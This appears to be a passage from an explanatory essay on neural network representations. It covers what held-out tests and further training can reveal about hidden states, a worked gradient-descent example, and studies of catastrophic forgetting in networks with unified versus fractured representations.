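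Held-out tests, which use inputs absent from training, can distinguish networks only if they compute different functions on those inputs, so they cannot separate the plain and mixed networks, which compute the same function everywhere. In practice, good performance on new data may still go together with orderly hidden states. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks with an added penalty for hidden activity that a second network could not easily compress. These networks drew a butterfly almost identical to an ordinary network's, but their hidden pictures were more regular.

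Networks learning division modulo 97 often fit the training examples long before they can solve new problems. With the same penalty, one such network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. This suggests that encouraging regularity helps a network find a general solution. It does not show that the solution requires regular hidden states, because one could scramble the trained network's hidden layer and adjust the next layer to compensate.

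### What further training reveals

Further training can distinguish networks that no fixed set of questions could. Suppose we train the plain and mixed networks on one new example, with input (1, 0) and target output (2, 0). Both networks initially output (1, 0) for this input. After one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, at a learning rate of 0.01, the plain network's output is about (1.02, 0), and its output for (0, 1) is unchanged. The mixed network's output is about (1.26, −0.25), so the second component, which was already right, has become wrong. Its output for (0, 1) has also shifted, to about (0.01, 1).

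That last shift occurs because the hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are very similar in the mixed network, so changing the output weights for one also affects the other. Similarity between hidden states can therefore affect how a network's performance changes with training, even when it doesn't affect the current answers. If A were only a rotation, the two networks would respond to training identically. A network's response to training can thus reveal something about the distances between its hidden states, but not what each unit does.

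In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) apply the same idea to the networks that Kumar and colleagues described. They train a network to produce a slightly different pattern on part of its input range, train it back to the original on the same part, and repeat the cycle many times. Then they check whether its output has worsened on the part they left out.

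Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, which is equally steep on both sides of zero. They built some networks by hand to compute both sides in a unified way and trained others from scratch. After repeated training on only the positive side, the hand-built networks forgot much less about the negative side than the others did. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies that drew the same pictures. New networks also forgot less if their training encouraged them to copy a unified network's internal states, which is evidence that the organisation itself makes the difference. But training could break the hand-built networks' organisation too if the new slope was too far from the old one.

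If a single weight sets the slope on both the positive and negative sides, the function is symmetrical whatever the weight's value. The network is then structure-preserving with respect to symmetry, because it needs no further rule to keep the sides equal. If different weights set the two slopes, the function is symmetrical only if the weights happen to match, so the network is relation-preserving at most. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a hypothesis unified when evidence for one part supports the others. With a shared weight, an example from the positive side is in effect also evidence about the negative side.

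However, a test of forgetting may not distinguish these two cases. Suppose we train both networks on positive inputs until the slope there is 1.2, changing only the weights that set the slopes, and then train them back to a slope of 1. With one shared weight, the output for −1 goes from 1 to 1.2 and back to 1. With two independent weights, it stays at 1. Neither network has forgotten anything by the end, although only one has a unified representation of the symmetry. The trained networks forgot because their weights were entangled as well as fractured. To detect a fracture without entanglement, a researcher would have to test negative inputs while the slope for positive inputs is still 1.2.
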